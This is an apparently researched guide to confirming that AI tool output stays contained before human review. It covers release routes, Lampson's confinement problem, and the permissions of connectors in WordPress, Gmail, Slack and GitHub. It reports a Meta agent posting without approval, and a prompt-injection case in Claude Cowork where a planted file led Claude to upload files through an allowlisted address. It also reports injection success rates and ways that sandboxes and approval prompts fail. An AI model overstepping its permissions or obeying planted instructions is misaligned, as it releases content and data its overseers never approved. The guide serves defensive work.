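# Sandboxing AI tool outputs: how to confirm that generated content stays contained before review

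## What it means for generated content to stay contained

Generative AI tools produce text, code, images and messages in response to written requests. In the simplest arrangement, a person copies the result and decides where it goes, but many tools now do this themselves. A website editor can draft a page and publish it, a mail assistant can write a reply and send it, and a coding agent (an AI model that takes actions through tools over several steps) can write a program and run it. An organisation that wants to try such a tool and read its output before anyone else does needs the output to stay contained until then. The usual solution is a sandbox, a restricted place to run software with enforced limits on files, processes and network access. People often assume, without checking, that a given sandbox keeps the output in.

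### Generated, held, released

An output passes through up to three states. It is generated once the model has produced it. It is held while only the people running the trial can see it and a step they control stands between it and everyone else. It is released once it becomes visible to, or acts on, anyone or anything outside the trial. A generated script that deletes records in a live customer database has been released even if nobody opens the file, because it has acted outside the trial.

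Review should happen while generated content is still contained, because a reviewer who finds a mistake then can simply delete it. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents built on large language models, a well-isolated system keeps planning and action far enough apart that someone or something can still check, delay or block a bad decision before it has side effects.

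A tool can release generated content without leaving any interval for review. Suppose a shop has linked its AI assistant to its mailing service through a connector, which lets an AI tool read from or act in another service. Omnisend's *MCP server*, the documentation for one such connector, includes a sample request to schedule a newsletter to subscribers for the next morning. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for these connectors.) The shop's owner types a similar request at six in the evening and goes home. The assistant writes the newsletter and schedules it, and the service sends it the next morning. The owner approved the request before the text existed, so unless the assistant or the service stops to ask a person, nobody reads the newsletter before the customers do.

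Other products handle the same request differently. Workato's *Mailchimp Campaign Management MCP server* describes a connector that can draft a campaign, schedule it, or, "with explicit user confirmation", send it immediately. In *Write access is here*, the newsletter service beehiiv describes a workflow in which the writer polishes a draft with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and then has Claude create the post in beehiiv. According to DevOpsCube's *Beehiiv MCP Server*, a third-party guide, the draft is held until the user publishes or schedules it by hand. The products look much alike from the chat window, and a vendor can change how they behave in an update.

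In 2026, a Meta employee asked an internal AI agent a question, and the agent posted its answer to an internal forum without the employee's approval, Futurism reported. A second employee acted on the answer, which was partly wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest level of severity but told reporters that nobody had misused user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the post was labeled as AI-generated, though the label did not help much. Keeping the post inside the company did not contain it either, because it reached a colleague outside the exchange in which someone should have checked it.

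A route is any path by which generated content can reach people or systems outside the trial, whether directly or through other software. There are four kinds:

- Publishing or sending: the tool itself posts the page, mails the letter or writes in the chat channel.
- Execution: generated code or commands run, and change whatever the machine can reach.
- Passive release: nobody sends anything, but a program fetches an address in the draft to build a preview, or a shared link opens the draft to whoever holds it.
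- Hand-over: the tool passes its output to other software, such as an automation that mails out each new row of a spreadsheet, and that software releases it.

### Earlier meanings of confinement and control

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early version of this problem. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it passes none of the data back to the program's owner. Researchers already knew how to build a "controlled environment" in which an untrustworthy program could run without accessing files it had no right to. But the program could still leak the data that the customer had deliberately given it. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem.

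Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data to its owner. It can remember the data until the owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can open, or send the owner a message. Less obviously, it can encode information in the bill for its services, because the owner must receive a copy. It can also vary how hard it works the machine, so that another program running at the same time can read the signal from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all".

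A confined program that calls no other program cannot leak, so total isolation would solve the problem. Lampson thought this rule quite impractical because almost any useful program has to call the operating system. He proposed a weaker rule instead, transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. He also required that the customer be able to determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system enforce this. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, a limit on how much information a covert channel can carry could be enough.

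Two of Lampson's remarks apply directly to AI tools. The first is that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers the customer can show to someone, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The second is that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Lampson worried about secrets flowing back to one interested party, while the risk in a newsletter trial is that unread text reaches the public, so signals hidden in processor load matter little to a shop. But his general warning still applies, because a preview that a chat program builds without being asked is similar to a channel that nobody thought of as a way to publish.

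The usual modern term is sandbox. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists four definitions of it from different publications, two of them nearly identical. The oldest, from a March 2000 bulletin, describes a system in which an untrusted application runs with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. Another describes isolating each guest operating system on a virtual machine from the others. The two nearly identical definitions describe a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". NIST cautions that the glossary is a collection and that nobody should treat its entries as official or preferred.

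NIST's definition of a sandbox makes an exception for authorised resources, so a sandbox can meet the definition without containing generated content. If its owner has authorised a mail connection, for example, mail can still leave. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case from Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs generated code inside a virtual machine. The machine could reach only addresses on an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations), which included Anthropic's own service because the product needs it to work. A malicious file in the user's folder induced Claude to upload other files through that permitted address to a stranger's account. Anthropic reports that the sandbox worked perfectly even though the data left. Like the bill in Lampson's example, the connection was necessary but could carry more than its designers intended.

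European law uses "sandbox" in a different sense. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework that a competent authority sets up, in which companies can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under supervision. They follow an agreed plan that sets out objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. The testing may take place "where appropriate in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment.

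So a system can be in a regulatory sandbox while its output reaches real people. Article 57 of the Act requires each member state to have at least one national sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027 (2026 in the earlier version). It describes a sandbox as a "controlled environment" but also permits supervised real-world testing within it. The control consists of a plan, safeguards and supervision by a regulator. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, changed other parts of Article 3 but did not change either definition. Anyone told by a vendor that a product "went through a sandbox" should therefore find out which kind, because going through a regulatory sandbox is not evidence that output stayed inside.

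### A working definition

An environment counts as contained, for holding output until review, if it meets three conditions. First, the people running the trial have closed every route out that they know of, or made it end at a stand-in (a test account, mailbox, website or database that replaces the real one). Second, something outside the model enforces the closure. Third, a test with a recorded result has shown that the closure works.

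The definition covers only "known" routes, in deference to Lampson, because nobody could establish that a system of ordinary complexity had closed every route. Containment is therefore a claim about a particular list on a particular date, and it can stop being true as soon as a colleague adds a connector. Stand-ins address his complaint about total isolation. A newsletter tool cut off from every mailing service is safe but impossible to try out, whereas one connected to a test mailbox can carry out all its steps. The definition requires a test, following his point about evidence, because a leak that nobody has noticed would produce no complaints.

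Enforcement outside the model is a newer concern. Jing and colleagues find it in many recent agent designs under different names, and summarise it as boundaries that the system enforces structurally instead of leaving them to prompt instructions. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions works only when the model follows it. Their survey does not measure how much the separation helps.

Three borderline cases show how the definition works.

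A private chat window contains generated text if the tool can only show that text to the person who asked for it. Anthropic notes that claude.ai, best known as a chat interface, also writes and runs code, generates files and calls connectors. A private chat with a live mail connector could send the text out by email. With the connectors off, and a test to confirm that they are off, the chat can qualify as contained. The text still passes through the vendor's servers, so the people running the trial have to decide beforehand whether those servers count as inside it. If they don't, no hosted tool can meet the definition.

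By the definition, content on an unlisted web page is not contained once the page is online, even if nobody outside the trial has the address yet. The page has no link from the site's menu and may not appear in search engines, but anyone with the address can open it. If the page instead requires a login that only members of the trial have, and a stranger's attempt to open it fails, the content is contained.

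A staging site is a private copy of a website where staff try out changes. Its pages may be properly shut off from the public, but if the copy has kept the original's mail settings, a test order can send a generated confirmation to a real customer. The environment as a whole then fails to contain its output. Confinement has to be transitive, so the mail service that the staging site calls needs to be confined too. Pointing it at a test mailbox would do, and sending a trial message would show whether the mail lands there.

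### Limits, supervision and instruction

There are three ways to keep a tool from releasing its output early, and products tend to mix them. The first is to limit what the tool can do, by withholding the password, blocking the network or substituting a stand-in. The second is to supervise what it does, usually with an approval prompt shown to a person before the tool acts. The third is to train or instruct the model not to publish without permission.

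Anthropic, which sells products that rely on all three, has published figures on the last two. Its usage data showed that people approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so people weren't necessarily careless. Anthropic thinks people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and it has since automated many approvals. The automated system catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours before they happen.

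Anthropic reports that on an outside benchmark, attacks using instructions hidden in what the model reads succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts. Claude did much worse when the harmful instruction came from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee was tricked into pasting in a harmful request that looked like routine work, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concludes that training and instruction shape what a model tends to do but do not limit what it is capable of doing. These are a vendor's figures about its own products, but a vendor would be unlikely to invent such unflattering results.

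A limit that a person can lift by clicking should be counted as supervision, because it is only as strong as the supervision behind it. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the restrictions. A command can run without them if a tired person approves it or a planted instruction is persuasive enough.

Only a limit can be confirmed before anyone has read any output, because it does not depend on how well the output is written. If a mail server refuses messages from the trial account, the shop owner can send a harmless test line to an outside address, see the refusal in the log, and expect the same refusal for a newsletter that does not exist yet, provided it takes the same route under the same settings. Supervision cannot be confirmed this way, because each approval covers one action as it comes up, and to judge that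 action properly the person has to read the content, which is the review that has not happened yet. For training and instruction, past behaviour gives a failure rate only for the cases somebody tried, and the next output may not resemble them.

These limits can still fail. Anthropic found that well-established isolation software held up across its products, but the allowlist component it had written itself failed. That component checked where traffic was going but not whose account would receive it, so a test that tried only forbidden addresses would have passed.

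## Finding every route from the tool to an outside audience

A trial has to begin with a list of every route from the AI tool to people outside the trial, because nobody can close a route they don't know about. Making the list requires checking both the tool and each place where those people could see its output. The tool's settings page shows only the links that somebody made there. It won't show an automation that a former colleague built two years ago to post every new file in a folder to the website. The website's list of connected apps may show that automation, though under a name that nobody associates with AI.

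### Starting from the tool

Working outward means writing down everything the tool can act through:

- Connectors and plugins, including any that a colleague added to a shared account.
- Scheduled tasks, which run a saved request at a set time whether or not anyone is at work.
- Webhooks, web addresses that start an action in another program when data arrives. Often anyone who has the address can start the action, so a webhook address in a file the tool can read may be a route.
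- Stored keys, meaning the passwords and access tokens that people leave in configuration files and scripts. A coding agent that can read a key can often use it.
- Logged-in browser sessions. An agent that operates a browser acts as whoever has logged in there, and the sites involved appear on no list of connectors.

For connectors built on MCP, it is possible to get an exact list of the actions available, such as creating a post. MCP calls these actions "tools", but this report calls them actions to avoid confusion with the AI tool on trial. The program at the far end of the connector is a server, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the MCP specification, requires it to answer a tools/list request with the actions currently available. The answer may depend on whose authorisation comes with the request, so whoever takes the inventory should send it with the trial's own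 credentials. An administrator's credentials could produce a different list.

A product description is a poor substitute for that list. Anthropic's *WordPress.com*, the directory entry for a connector to that website service, advertises "60+ abilities", from checking visitor statistics to updating a page. CMSWire's *WordPress.com enables AI agents to write, manage content* counts 19 write operations at launch, and the owner can switch each of them on or off for each site. The switches are in the WordPress.com account's MCP settings, according to Webhosting.today's *WordPress.com gives AI agents write access to your site* (2026). They are more useful for an inventory than the advertised total because a person can record whether each one is on or off.

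### Starting from each destination

Most services have a page that lists the apps with access to an account. Several services split this list into parts, so it is easy to check one part and miss the others.

Google sorts linked apps into three groups. "Sign in with Google" covers apps that use the Google account as a login. "Linked account" covers services that Google can reach, such as a music service that plays a song on request. "Access to your Google Account" covers apps that can reach into the account, and these can do more than read it. Google gives the example of a film editor that uploads a video to the owner's YouTube channel. An office trying out another company's AI tool should look under "Access to your Google Account". If the tool is one of Google's own assistants, the office should also look under "Linked account", because those links lead from Google to other services.

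Similarly, an empty Connectors screen in WordPress, the website software, is no evidence that an outside AI tool cannot post. The screen, added to the settings in version 7.0, is for connections that let the website call an AI model. *Introducing the Connectors API in WordPress 7.0* (2026) names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the three featured connections. According to WordPress's guide, *Settings Connectors screen*, an accompanying plugin can use them to generate titles, excerpts and images. An AI tool that logs in to the website from outside uses a different setting. On WordPress.com it connects through the MCP settings, and on other WordPress sites it may connect through a plugin such as Axtolab's AI Connector, which accepts either a password created for one program or OAuth, a standard way of letting one service act in another without sharing the main password.

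Slack, the workplace chat service, lists installed apps and custom integrations on separate pages under "Manage apps", as described in *Remove apps and customised integrations from your workspace*. The custom integrations are older tools that Slack plans to retire, so a forgotten connection may well be among them. The list can also grow during a trial, because any member can install an app by default, according to Slack's *Manage app settings and permissions*. Even if an owner restricts members to apps from Slack's own marketplace, they can still create and install internal ones.

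GitHub hosts code and the files behind many websites. Its applications page has one tab for GitHub Apps and another for OAuth apps, and each person in the trial has to check both tabs on their own page. Only the person who authorised a GitHub App can revoke that authorisation, so an organisation's owner cannot do it for everyone. The owner can, however, uninstall the app to end its access to the organisation's own files. GitHub's *Reviewing your authorized OAuth apps* advises looking for new applications with expansive permissions, such as access to private repositories.

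In Microsoft's My Apps portal, an employee can choose "Manage your application" to see an app's permissions. According to Microsoft's *Edit or revoke application permissions in the My Apps portal*, the upper part of the window lists permissions the employee granted and can revoke, and the lower part lists those an administrator granted, which the employee cannot revoke. Administrators can see both kinds in the admin center for Entra, Microsoft's identity service. They can withdraw their own consent there with a click, but Microsoft's *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications* explains that withdrawing a user's consent takes a script or a direct call to Microsoft's programming interface. The user can then consent again unless the organisation blocks it.

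Even both Microsoft views together may be incomplete, because Exchange (mail) and Teams (chat) have their own authorisation systems, which an administrator has to check separately. Some apps, such as the background services Microsoft describes, also hold permissions that work when nobody is signed in. The check should also cover meeting software. UW-Madison's *Manage OAuth permissions for Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, and Zoom* treats Zoom alongside the two office suites.

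### Routes that pass through other software

Both searches can succeed and still miss a hand-over route, in which the tool only saves a file and other software publishes it. Searching from the tool leads to a folder where the file seems to stop, while searching from the website leads to an automation account that has existed for years. To find the route, someone has to notice that the automation takes its material from that folder.

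The simplest case is a folder watcher, a program that checks a folder and acts on each new file, for example by uploading it or mailing it to a list. Workflow platforms such as Zapier, Make and n8n do the same across services. A user picks a trigger, such as a new row in a spreadsheet, and one or more actions, such as a post on the website and a message to customers. The platform carries out those actions with logins the user stored when building the workflow, so the AI tool's output can reach the website even if the tool itself has no access to it. An organisation can also run n8n on its own machine, where someone checking the office's online accounts would not find it.

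Many organisations keep the text of their website in a repository, a store of files that records every change. After each change, a build service automatically regenerates the pages and puts them online. A coding agent that saves an edit to such a repository may therefore have published it, even though none of its actions was labelled "publish".

Software can also read chat channels. After the February exercise described earlier, Anthropic staff shared the harmful request in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's AI agents read Slack and might pick up the request. The staff added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that they would notice if one did. They understood the danger of the text very well, but had posted it before thinking of the software that would read it.

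A reviewer can find most hand-overs by checking what else reads from each place the tool can write, and what triggers each account that can publish or send and where that account gets its material. On a workflow platform, both answers are in the list of active workflows, since each one shows its trigger. On a website, a person can go through the last month of posts in the activity log and match each to the colleague who made it. A post that no colleague remembers making probably came from an automation. This check misses automations that didn't run that month, such as a rule triggered by the annual report.

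### The inventory as a graph

A list with more than a few entries stops showing what leads where, so it helps to draw a directed graph (a set of points joined by arrows). The points are the tool, every place its content can go, and every audience. An arrow means that content can move from one point to the other in that direction, whether a person, the tool or other software moves it.

Some arrows are closed, meaning that something outside the model blocks them. Others are gated, so content moves on only after a person has seen and approved it. The rest are open. On this map, the content is contained if every path from the tool to an outside audience crosses at least one closed or gated arrow.

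To check this by hand, a reviewer marks the tool, then marks every point that an open arrow reaches from a marked point, and repeats the second step until a round adds no new marks. The environment fails if any outside audience is marked. This test is equivalent to Lampson's rule that confinement must be transitive, because the marking continues through every program that receives the content.

The result depends on how carefully people draw the arrows. An arrow of unknown status should count as open. Each account in a service also needs its own point. In the Claude Cowork incident described earlier, the files went to a stranger's Anthropic account, but a map with a single point for "Anthropic" would have looked safe. Anthropic now thinks of adding an address to an allowlist as permitting every function that anyone can reach through it.

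A gate has to prevent the tool itself from publishing before review. If the tool saves a draft but its account can also publish, it could still skip the draft step. WordPress.com saves an agent's new posts as drafts by default, but Gilbane reports that changes to pages already online go live as soon as the user confirms them. A map of that connector therefore needs separate arrows for new posts and changes to live pages. The user's confirmation is a gate on a live change only if the user has read the change itself, not just a description of it.

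An agent that can create a scheduled task, edit a workflow or install an app can also add routes that are missing from the original map. Permission to change an automation therefore counts as an open route to everything that automation could reach.

### A communications office with four paths

Suppose a charity's three-person communications office wants to try an AI writing assistant for a month. The staff plan to read everything it writes before anyone else does. They list the routes from the tool to an outside audience and find four.

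The assistant has a connector to the charity's main website. It also saves drafts in a shared folder, and a volunteer who has since left built a workflow rule that posts each new file in that folder to the same website. The assistant can edit the repository behind the charity's separate events site, which a build service regenerates after every change. It can also write in the office's chat channel, where two designers from an outside agency are guests.

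| Route | Trigger | Credential used | Audience | Off switch | Can release be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant → main website | Someone asks the assistant to publish, or it does so during a longer task | The assistant's token for the website | Anyone on the web | The publish action in the connector's settings | Partly. Staff can take the page down, but people may have read or copied it |
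| Assistant → shared folder → workflow rule → main website | A new file appears in the folder | The website login that the volunteer stored in the workflow platform | Anyone on the web | Pause the rule, or take away the assistant's access to the folder | Partly, and probably later, because nobody expects the post |
| Assistant → repository → automatic build → events site | The assistant saves a change | The assistant's repository token, then the build service's own key | Anyone on the web | Turn off automatic builds, or block the assistant from the files that the build uses | Partly. The service can rebuild the old version, but readers may have seen the new one |
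| Assistant → chat channel | Someone asks for a post, or a scheduled task makes one | The chat app's token | Staff and two agency guests | Remove the app from the channel | Partly. Staff can delete the message, but the guests may already have read it |

The manager switches off the publish button in the assistant's settings, which closes the first path but leaves the other three open. Marking the graph again still gives the public a mark, because open arrows lead from the assistant to the folder, from the folder to the workflow rule, and from the rule to the main website. The assistant's drafts therefore still appear on the site.

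Removing the assistant from the website's list of connected apps would not help either, because the workflow rule uses the volunteer's login and the website cannot detect that an AI wrote the file. The table has a column for credentials because two routes to the same audience can use different ones, so revoking one credential may leave the other route working.

The office can close the remaining paths at different points. Closing the last arrow, into the main website, would close two paths at once but would also stop the staff's own posts. Pausing the workflow rule would affect only people who still rely on it, possibly nobody. Giving the assistant a new folder that no rule monitors would disturb nobody, but it works only if the assistant loses access to the old folder, because just telling it to use the new one leaves the old arrow open. For the events site, the office can require a staff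 member to approve each change before it reaches the files that the build service uses. This works only if the assistant's account cannot approve its own changes.

Every row in the table's last column is marked "partly" because an undo feature can't help once someone outside has read the content. On WordPress.com, a deleted post stays in the trash for 30 days, while deleting a category or tag is permanent, according to Webhosting.today. The trash protects the charity against losing its own material, but it does nothing about a false statement that a journalist read ten minutes after it went up. The chat message has the smallest audience of the four, and staff could telephone both guests.

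### Labels on a connector's actions

An MCP server can attach labels to its actions, known as annotations, which look as if they could fill in part of the inventory automatically. In a blog post on the subject, Model Context Protocol (2026) sets out the four that describe behaviour, each of them true or false:

- readOnlyHint: the action changes nothing. The default is false.
- destructiveHint: if the action does change something, the change may destroy what was there instead of only adding to it. The default is true.
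- idempotentHint: repeating the action with the same details is safe. The default is false.
- openWorldHint: the action deals with an open-ended set of outside parties and not a closed domain. The default is true.

By default, an action without labels counts as one that can change or destroy things and reach the outside world. This precaution works only if the AI application applies it. Many servers come without labels, and applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

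The labels are called hints because whoever writes the server writes them, and nothing in the protocol makes them true. An action that deletes files can be labeled read-only. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered what use an application could make of a label it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to keep the labels, call them all hints and require applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, part of the documentation for programmers, adds that applications should never decide whether to use an action based on labels from an untrusted server.

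Even honest labels have a limit in a trial like the charity's, because none of the four shows whether strangers will be able to read the output. The blog post advises authors to mark additive operations as non-destructive. Publishing a new page is additive, so an honest author could mark it non-destructive, and an application that warns only about destructive actions would let it through without a warning. OpenWorldHint comes closer to what the charity needs to know, but the post acknowledges that "external" can mean outside the company network or outside the machine, depending on where the server runs.

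A label on one action also can't describe the whole path its output takes. Saving a file to a shared folder is a modest, closed-domain action, and its author could label it accurately. But in the charity's office, a rule that the author has never heard of sends the file on to the public website. The Model Context Protocol blog post makes the same point about data theft, where the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out. People often combine connectors from several servers in one session, and the post locates the risk in the session as a whole. It recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

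The labels are still useful for the map. Any action marked open-world can go on it without further checking, but a label that marks an action as free of a risk needs checking before an arrow is removed. In March 2026 no MCP application showed the labels in its approval prompts or let users filter by them, so the person taking the inventory will probably have to read them in the server's response to tools/list. More labels may be added, with five open proposals according to the blog post and six according to the charter of the Model Context Protocol group that studies them.

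### Remote and local connectors

An inventory also goes out of date, and how fast depends partly on where a connector's code runs. A local connector runs on the user's own machine, where the user can read the code and pin the version. Pinning means allowing only one exact release to run, so the code stays the same until somebody decides to change it. A remote connector runs on the vendor's servers, and each request gets whatever version is running there at the time. Anthropic points out that such a connector can change at any time after the user has approved it, and the approval may no longer apply.

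The WordPress.com connector changed in this way within weeks. The Next Web (2026) reports that the official connector for Claude launched in February 2026 and could only read a site. In March, WordPress.com added the ability to write. According to Gilbane, the server is opt-in and WordPress.com enables nothing on it by default, so the update may not have opened a route on anyone's site. But a February inventory that listed the connector as "cannot write" would have been wrong by the end of March, because one of the charity's staff could then have turned writing on with a setting that did not exist when the entry was made.

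MCP lets a server change its list of actions over time and announce the changes, but the notices aren't reliable enough to depend on. The specification says a server that supports them "SHOULD" send one to applications that have asked for them, which in specifications means a strong recommendation, not a requirement. The notices also cover only the list, so a vendor can change what "save post" does without triggering one if the name stays the same.

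Some services can require a review before an app gains new permissions. When the developer of a Slack app changes its scopes (the actions that its access token allows), members may have to request the app again so that somebody can review the new scopes, according to Salesforce's *Consider security and user needs*. If the app's manager refuses them, members can keep using the existing version. However, an app can start using its existing scopes differently without triggering this review, and Slack's *Understand app permissions* warns that older apps may already have access to a wide range of actions.

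Pinning has limits as well. A pinned local connector to a mail service always sends the same requests, but the remote service can change what it does with them. A local connector is easier to inspect, but it may run outside the sandbox. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic moved local connectors outside the virtual machine, partly because some had to work with other programs on the computer, and it now treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install.

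For remote connectors, it is practical to date each row of the inventory, save the server's tools/list response next to it, and compare that with a new response before each session of the trial. This comparison reveals new actions and altered descriptions, but it cannot reveal a change in what an action does if its name and description stay the same. The only way to find such a change is to try the action with harmless content and see where the content goes.

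## Permissions to publish, post and send

For most office tools, the receiving service can block a request to publish, post or send something, because it checks each request against the sender's permissions. A website can refuse a post from an assistant's account just as it would refuse one from a new colleague. The people running a trial therefore need to find out what the service will accept from the tool, which may be more than the tool's own menu offers.

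### How scope, role and destination rules combine

A request to release content has to pass three checks:

- Scope. The tool's access token has to allow the action.
- Role. The token belongs to an account, and the service limits what that account can do. On a WordPress site, an Editor can publish and a Subscriber can't.
- Destination rules. The particular website, channel or repository may add conditions of its own, such as a second person's approval before a change goes live.

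An assistant can publish, post or send content only if its token's scope, its account's role and the destination all allow that action. For example, an assistant whose token allows publishing still can't publish if its account can only write drafts, nor can one connected to an administrator's account if its token allows only reading. Removing permission for an action at any one of these three points is enough to block it.

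The formula covers a single credential. A tool that can use several credentials has the combined effective permissions of all of them, E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …, including credentials that belong to software further along the route. This is why switching off the assistant's publish action in the communications office still left a way to publish through the volunteer's login.

The sets can also depend on one another. Many services let administrators bypass rules that apply to everyone else, so a high-privilege role can enlarge D as well as R. A trial account should therefore not be an administrator, even if a destination rule seems to cover everything.

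### WordPress: a role that can write but not publish

According to WordPress's *Roles and Capabilities*, the built-in Contributor role lets users write and manage their own posts but not publish them. The Author role adds the `publish_posts` capability and also lets users upload files and edit published posts.

An outside program creates posts through the site's REST interface, a set of web addresses that accept requests from software. WordPress's *Posts* lists five statuses that a request can specify: publish, future (scheduled), draft, pending and private. The code in *WP_REST_Posts_Controller::handle_status_param* allows draft and pending for any account that can create a post. The other three require the publish_posts permission, so a Contributor's token can't publish or schedule a post. When a trial team tests the account, it can look for the error message saying that the user is not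 allowed to publish posts of this type.

According to WordPress's *wp_insert_post*, the function that writes posts into the database saves a post as a draft if the request names no status. But a tool running under an Author account can override this default by setting the status to "publish". The sample code on the same page does this, so a programmer who copies it will build a tool that posts immediately.

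The function also compares the requested status with the date. A "publish" request dated a minute or more ahead becomes a scheduled post. A "future" request dated less than a minute ahead, or in the past, becomes a published one. If an assistant with an Author's account tries to schedule a post for tomorrow so that someone can read it first, but enters a past year by mistake, the post goes live immediately.

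WordPress checks the right to publish in its REST interface, before the request reaches wp_insert_post. That function checks the right only to decide whether a pending post can have a custom web address, and otherwise accepts the status it receives. A plugin on the site can call the function directly, so the plugin's programmer has to add the check. The Contributor role therefore protects well against a tool that connects through the REST interface, but an AI plugin installed on the site needs its own test.

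A WordPress Contributor can't upload images or edit pages, so the role may be too limited for some trials. For those, the site owner can create a custom role, such as one that can edit pages but not publish them. Allowing uploads is riskier because WordPress normally stores uploaded files at addresses that anyone can open. Comments need a separate check because the site's discussion settings control whether they appear without review.

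The account's role matters especially on a self-hosted site because the usual credential has no permission limits of its own. WordPress's *Application Passwords* describes a password that an owner creates for one program and ties to one user account. The program can then do everything that account's role allows. PublishPress's *Keep WordPress Safe When Using Application Passwords and AI Tools* warns that if an administrator creates the password under their own name, the AI tool gets administrator-level access. PublishPress has an interest in this warning because it sells a plugin that restricts these passwords, but the warning follows from how they work. A free alternative is to create a separate Contributor account for the tool and make the password there.

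A plugin's control panel can make an agent look more restricted than it is. The WordPress directory page for *Agent Abilities for MCP*, a third-party plugin, describes a switch for each action an agent can take and an optional mode, off by default, that forces new content to draft. The developer explains that the switches cover only requests sent through the plugin's own address. An agent with an Application Password for an Author's account could bypass that address and publish through the site's ordinary interface. The plugin's other login method, OAuth, issues tokens that work only at the plugin's address, but in the simplest setup the agent acts as the person who approved the connection, who may well be an administrator.

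On WordPress.com, the hosted service, user roles apply to agents as well as people. The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026) reports that an agent connected through a Contributor's account can draft but cannot publish.

### Gmail: no scope for drafts alone

No Gmail scope allows an app to write drafts without also allowing it to send. Google publishes the full list, and these are the scopes that matter most for a trial:

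| Scope | What it allows | Can the app send? | Google's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send | Yes | Restricted |
| gmail.addons.current.action.compose | Manage drafts and send while the user interacts with an add-on | Yes, during that interaction | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.send | Send on the user's behalf | Yes | Sensitive |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send | Yes | Restricted |
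| gmail.insert | Add messages to the user's own mailbox | No | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | No | Restricted |

A mail connector that offers only a "create draft" action and has never sent an email may still have a token that permits sending. In that case, only the connector's code prevents it from sending the draft, and the vendor can change that code.

The category names don't reliably indicate whether a scope allows sending, because they chiefly reflect how much of the user's data an app can reach. The add-on scope in the "non-sensitive" group allows an app to send mail, while the "restricted" scope gmail.readonly does not. An office that picks the mildest-sounding category could therefore give its tool permission to send.

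The simplest solution is to give the tool no permission to write in Gmail. It shows the draft in its own window, and a colleague copies the text into a message after reading it. If the trial must include drafting in the mailbox, the office can use a separate account and have its mail domain's administrator restrict which addresses that account can write to, since the scope doesn't restrict them. An organisation that builds its own tool could also use gmail.insert to place a finished text in the reviewer's mailbox as an ordinary message, after checking that the mailbox doesn't forward its contents anywhere.

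The token should also lack gmail.settings.basic, which lets an app create and change filters. A filter acts on mail that arrives later without a further request from the tool.

### Slack: posting limited by place

Slack's scopes mostly limit where an app can post and under whose name. The basic scope, chat:write, lets an app post and schedule messages in conversations it belongs to. Adding chat:write.public lets it post in public channels it hasn't joined. An incoming webhook posts to one chosen channel. None of these is a draft-only permission. If a connector offers to "draft" a Slack message while its token includes chat:write, the office should treat the draft step as a setting of the tool, because the token still allows the connector to post.

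An assistant that only summarises conversations or suggests replies needs only read scopes, and a person can paste in the reply. If reviewers need to see messages in a channel during the trial, the office can create a private channel containing only the reviewers and the app. The app's token should then have neither chat:write.public nor channels:join, which lets an app join public channels by itself.

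This arrangement has gaps. A colleague can invite the app into another channel, where it can then post without any change to its scope. An app with chat:write may also be able to send direct messages to members, so the trial team should test this with a harmless message. With the files:write scope, an app can also share content in a channel by uploading files. If the app holds a user token instead of a bot token, it posts as that user and can reach the same conversations as the user.

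### GitHub: a gate on merging

GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens can cover selected repositories and give separate permissions for different kinds of work. Write access to Contents lets an agent save changes to the files, and write access to Pull requests lets it propose changes for others to merge. But no token permission lets an agent save to a side branch (a parallel version of the files) while blocking it from saving to the main branch. That limit has to be set at the destination, with a rule that protects the main branch.

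The rule should require a pull request and at least one approval before anything merges. GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, which works well if the agent has its own account and no access to a reviewer's. Three settings can undo the protection:

- Administrators may be able to bypass the rule unless the owner applies it to them too.
- An approval may remain valid after the agent adds more changes, so the version that merges can contain text that nobody read. The owner can make new changes cancel earlier approvals.
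- Automatic merging completes a pull request as soon as it meets the requirements. If those consist only of automated tests, no person sees the change. If they include an approval, the reviewer's click may be the last step before publication.

If the repository is private and its main branch is protected, the agent has close to draft-only permission, as long as no build service publishes the side branches.

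In a public repository, anyone can read a side branch or a pull request as soon as it appears. This includes pull requests that GitHub marks as "draft", because that mark only prevents merging. Running the trial in a separate private repository avoids this. A fork, GitHub's linked copy, won't work because a fork of a public repository is also public.

### Ways to close a route, from strongest to weakest

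The ranking below depends on how much else has to go right for the measure to work.

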